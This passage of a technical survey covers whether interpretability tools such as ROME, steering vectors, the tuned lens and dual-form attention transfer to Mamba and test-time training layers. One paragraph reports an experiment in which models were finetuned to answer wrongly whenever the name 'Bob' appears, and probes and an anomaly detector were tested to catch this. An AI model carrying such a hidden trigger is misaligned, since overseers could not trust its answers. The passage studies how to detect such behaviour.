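*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* compares Mamba with Pythia, a transformer, both with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers patched activations for 400 facts, swapping, for example, Michael Jordan for Pelé in a prompt about which sport he played. As in transformers, activations mattered most at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in later layers. But Mamba had no counterpart to the transformer's MLP, whose output matters at the subject's last token but not at the end of the prompt.

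ROME worked on three matrices in each Mamba block, across a range of early and middle layers, and gave the best results on the block's output matrix. The researchers also tested whether a linear function could extract a fact from the subject's representation. It recovered more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

The tool that depends most directly on attention transferred least well to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can stop information from flowing from one token to another by removing a single attention weight. Removing an entry from one of Mamba's hidden matrices is not equivalent, because these matrices describe only the state-space step. Before that step, a convolution and a nonlinear function have already mixed nearby tokens, which makes it hard to remove one token's information from another. The researchers instead replaced a token's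 contribution to all later tokens with an average. In the early middle layers, doing this to the words that specify the relation cut the probability of the right answer by up to half.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three more tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent language model. Steering vectors changed the probability of a target behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a similar transformer, and barely affected some behaviors in either. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also steered behavior. Combining the two methods had a slightly larger effect than using one alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. The tuned lens, which trains a small linear map at each layer to read out the model's provisional next-token prediction, also worked, and its predictions improved in later layers.

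The third test matters most for safety. Paulo and colleagues finetuned models to answer wrongly when a prompt contained the name Bob and correctly when it contained Alice. They trained simple classifiers on activations from easy Alice prompts, then tested whether the classifiers could identify the right answer on hard Bob prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer over eleven tasks, but its scores on Mamba were near chance for two of the arithmetic tasks (0.49 and 0.52). A detector meant to flag Bob prompts as unusual did slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer.

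These tools can still work after a change of architecture, which is good for oversight, but this is mostly not because of the equivalence with attention. ROME needs a linear map, and steering and the tuned lens need a residual stream, which recurrent language models also have. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* offers another explanation for the similar results. Any model that reads from left to right can recognize a subject only once it reaches the subject's last token, so it makes sense to recall facts there.

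These experiments covered models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Paulo and colleagues excluded a hybrid with attention layers and didn't test circuit-level methods. Their results may therefore not hold for a model like Qwen3.8-27B, in which a circuit could run through both attention and recurrent layers.

### Attention over the training examples

A layer trained by gradient descent acts as linear attention, with its training inputs as keys and its error signals as values, as in the finetuning formula that Dai and colleagues reversed. This dual form dates from the 1960s, but *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* used it to inspect networks by recording every input to every layer during training.

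A small network that recognized handwritten digits with 97 percent accuracy had 384,000 such records per layer. For each test image, the researchers added up the attention weights by class. Among images the network classified correctly, the class with the most attention in the last layer was the correct one 84.7 percent of the time. Among images it misclassified, that class matched the network's answer 60.1 percent of the time and the true label 20.6 percent of the time.

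This result is less impressive when compared with the first layer, whose attention weights are dot products between raw images and involve nothing learned. Those weights already indicated the right class for 75.1 percent of the correctly classified images.

The researchers also trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, which lowered its accuracy on digits from 97 to 45 percent. When the network mistook a 1 for a 3, attention in the last layer went mostly to dresses, the clothing class that shared the label 3. In this form no training record is erased, so ignoring the clothing records would restore the old performance. Treating forgetting as interference is a real insight, but ignoring those records amounts to undoing the later training.

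When a small recurrent language model processed a sentence about a warship, the highest attention weights went to similarly worded training sentences about other warships. Lists of the highest-weighted examples are easy to overinterpret because they leave out the errors. A training example with a weight of 5 and an error of 0.01 contributes 0.05 to the output, while one with a weight of 1 and an error of 0.4 contributes eight times as much. The method also needs a record of the whole training run, so it can't be applied to a finished model.

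### Do test-time training layers memorize?

A test-time training layer contains a small network whose weights are updated as the model processes text. In the version with key-value binding, each token triggers a gradient step that trains the network to return the token's value when given its key. The layer then feeds the query to the updated network. Designers usually describe this as memorizing the text and looking things up in it, and have added better optimizers and deeper networks to improve the memory.

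Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue against this description. They tested LaCT on text and on rendering scenes from new viewpoints, and ViTTT on image classification. With extra gradient steps per token at test time, the models fitted the keys and values better but did worse at their tasks. Queries and keys also had very different distributions, so the small network received queries unlike the keys it had trained on.

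Two further changes should have been disastrous for a memory. In one, Liu and colleagues retrained the models with gradient ascent, which makes the fit worse. In the other, they replaced the queries with keys. Neither did much harm:

| Version | Text (perplexity, lower is better) | New views (image quality in dB) | Image classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
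| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |
| Training only the last inner layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

Their explanation applies the dual form to the small network, whose training examples are the tokens of the text. If its last layer is linear and has no bias, so that it computes $W\phi(x)$, then after token $t$ the output is

$$o_t = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i\le t} g_i\,\phi_i(k_i)^\top\Big)\,\phi_{t+1}(q_t)$$

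where $W_0$ is the last layer's starting weight matrix and $g_i$ is the negative gradient at the small network's output times the step size. Gradient ascent flips the sign of $g_i$, and the rest of the model can learn to compensate, for instance by flipping its values. The subscripts on $\phi$ show that the earlier inner layers change too, so a key used as a query still gets different features.

The theorem alone can't settle whether a layer memorizes, because linear attention is itself an associative memory. The case against memorization therefore depends on the experiments, some of which are stronger than others. Taking extra steps at test time also creates a mismatch with training, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and that mismatch could hurt performance even if the layer does memorize. The gradient ascent result is stronger because they retrained the models, but both designs train the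 small network to maximize the dot product between its output and the value. That objective has no optimum. If the value is 5, an output of 50 scores better than an output of 5, so a better score needn't mean more accurate recall.

The delta rule minimizes squared error instead, which makes a sign flip harder to compensate for. If a key returns 3 and the target is 5, gradient ascent with a step of 0.5 moves the answer to 2 and then to 0.5. The error grows by half each time, whatever the target is, so the evidence against memorization may not extend to delta-rule layers. These layers also did better than simple addition when Schlag and colleagues tested them on overwriting old values.

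The linear-attention view led to a useful design prediction that several components were redundant, and Liu and colleagues removed them one by one. Training only the last inner layer gave the best results on all three tasks. With that change and without weight normalization, the layer can process tokens in parallel, which made it up to 4 times faster and sped up training of the whole language model by a factor of 1.19.

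A deeper inner network helped with new views, and a step that evens out the directions of each update helped with text. Removing that step raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80, so plain linear attention doesn't do everything the original layer does.
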